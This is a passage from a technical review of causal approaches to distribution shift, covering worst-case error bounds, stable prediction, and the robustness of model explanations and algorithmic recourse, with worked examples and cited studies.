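| Driving history, type of car and cushioning | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The first two changes have different causes. The model predicts low claims for anyone with no driving history, so a customer who can alter that record can always mislead it. Worse cushioning leads to more high claims, but the model cannot detect it because cushioning is not an input. A set limited to changes in the model's inputs would have excluded this second change.

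Wang and colleagues also calculate lower bounds by searching directly for harmful changes. In eight tests on three networks, the upper and lower bounds never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points. One test covered about 10^36 possible interventions, and the upper bound took a single pass through the calculation. The guarantee therefore takes little computation and is fairly tight, provided that the graph and the fixed mechanisms are right.

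### Predictions that do not use unstable arrows

A developer can build a model that the expected shifts cannot affect, rather than measure the worst case. Subbaswamy and colleagues label as unstable every arrow in the causal graph that might change. They then look for a stable distribution of the outcome, meaning one that stays the same however much those arrows change.

They illustrate this with a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and from stylistic features of the image, such as text and orientation. Hospital departments have different styles, and the data don't include the department. There are three ways to deal with the unstable arrow from department to style:

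1. **Conditioning** means choosing which variables to use. In this graph, using either the X-ray or the style lets the unstable arrow affect the prediction, so the only stable choice is to use neither and predict the overall rate of pneumonia.
2. **Intervening** means predicting as if someone had set the style from outside. This removes every arrow into style, so the model can still use the X-ray.
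3. **Counterfactuals** can remove a single arrow and leave the others. If X affects Z with a known strength λ in a linear system, for example, the model can use Z − λX in place of Z.

Each level can keep at least as much information as the one before, but later levels require more causal knowledge. Source data are always enough to estimate distributions at the first level, but not always those at the other two.

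In linear systems with Gaussian noise, a stable model has the same average squared error in every environment. A model that also uses the unstable arrows is more accurate in environments similar to the source, but can be much less accurate in environments that differ greatly from it.

They found a similar pattern in 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, using each season in turn as the source. The graph was unknown, so they used data from all the seasons to find a stable set of inputs: humidity and wind speed.

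| Model | Median squared error, source season | Average squared error, other seasons | Range of errors, other seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 37 | 51 | 105 |
| Stable inputs | 41 | 58 | 35 |

The stable model was worse on average even in the other seasons, but its errors varied much less. A stable model makes sense for someone who has to avoid the occasional disaster, but less sense for someone who expects moderate shifts. Thams and colleagues also object that stable models guard against arbitrarily large changes when the real ones may be small.

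### Tighter guarantees and shifts outside the set

Some restriction is unavoidable for explanations. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a simplified explanation always fails under some shift if there is a group of cases on which it is systematically wrong. Suppose that predictions based on the explanation are about as accurate overall as those of the true model, to within ε, but that their loss is higher by at least d in this group. If a shift mixes the original data with extra cases from the group, and the extra cases have weight λ, the explanation's disadvantage is at least

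λd − ε

With d = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, a weight of 20% gives a disadvantage of at least 0.05. Li concludes that no single explanation can be valid under distribution shift and proposes using a set of explanations. The formula also supports the milder conclusion that a small shift may reveal only a small error, since a weight of 5% guarantees a disadvantage of only 0.005. The theorem allows any group of cases, including one that no change in the mechanisms would make more common. Restricting the shifts to plausible changes in mechanisms could rule out many of these failures.

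The guarantee does not cover shifts outside the restricted set. If the first hospital allows only for age mixes with up to 80% older patients, it can guarantee an average squared error of at most 0.114. In the earlier case where 80% of the second hospital's patients are older and half of those have low blood pressure, the actual error is 0.138, which also exceeds the bound of 0.135 for any age mix. The bound of 0.240 still holds, but it is nearly three times the source error and would probably have led the second hospital to reject a usable model. A change in the risk of death itself could push the error above all three bounds.

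Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case figure can create false confidence if the specified shifts leave out important real changes. More recent methods have similar gaps. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) notes that more information about possible shifts narrows the set of test distributions. Its causal model allows interventions on the inputs but not on the outcome or hidden causes, so its guarantees don't cover changes caused by intervening on either of these. An arrow drawn in the wrong direction also makes a guarantee apply to the wrong set of shifts.

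### Combining causal graphs with robust explanations

Nobody appears to have published a feature attribution, or a simple model that imitates a complex one, that is guaranteed to hold under a set of mechanism shifts defined by a causal graph. Research on explanations and research on these shifts have remained mostly separate.

The successors to ROPE do not use a causal graph. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates a range for each Shapley value by randomly adding a few unlabelled cases to the leaves of a decision tree. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score that equals 1 if the average attribution stays the same under a shift. A high score is weak evidence of a good explanation, because a method that gave every prediction the same attribution would also score 1.

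Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, study explanations that describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few learned directions. When the inputs change, for instance to another language, the model uses different directions and the explanation no longer fits. They prove that this mismatch is at most proportional to the change in the activity's second moments (the average products of pairs of activity values). Their method rotates the learned directions to fit unlabelled data from the new distribution. It matched or beat full retraining in tests that switched off parts of the explanation and measured the effect on the model. However, the method repairs an explanation after a shift rather than guarding against shifts in advance.

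Graph-based sets of distributions have become more common in methods for prediction and decision-making. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a causal model to shape the set of distributions that a predictor must handle. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) does something similar for policies that choose between actions.

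Among kinds of explanation, the closest link is algorithmic recourse, which tells people what they could change to reverse a decision, such as a refused loan. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) made this advice robust to later updates of the model, but did not use a causal graph. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used one to define their elliptical set of similar people, who differ from the person receiving the advice by causal changes. They prove that, under common assumptions, the advice that requires the least effort can fail after an arbitrarily small change in the person's circumstances, because it moves the person only just past the decision boundary. However, their set contains variations of one individual, not shifts in a population.

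Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, look for advice that works under every causal graph that fits the data. In a simulation with a chain of 20 variables, 20 graphs fitted equally well. Requiring success under all of them produced advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251 of them. Requiring success under only 80% of the graphs produced advice for 436 people but worked for 184, because the true graph could be among the four that the method was allowed to ignore. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted models. The method covers a set of graphs rather than a set of shifts, but in both cases the guarantee no longer holds if the true graph or shift is outside the set covered.

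*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) connects a detailed causal model to a simpler one and limits the worst error of this connection over a set of noise distributions. The simpler model could explain the detailed one, but the method does not explain a predictor in terms of its inputs.

Part of the missing combination would be easy to build. The approximation of Thams and colleagues works for any loss that can be calculated for each source record, and the disagreement between an explanation and a model is such a loss. It doesn't even require outcomes, as long as the shifting mechanisms involve only the inputs. For the explanation x1 − 0.8x2 above, a is zero and b is 0.08 when the mean of X1 shifts by δ, so the formula gives

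average squared distance from f = 0.0404 + 0.04δ²

At δ = 1 this is 0.08, matching the worst case in the earlier table, and the formula is exact in this linear system. An analyst could therefore already use a graph to check an existing explanation. Training a new one would be harder, because the worst shift changes whenever the explanation does, and ROPE's shortcut of moving each record separately would have to carry every change through to the downstream variables.
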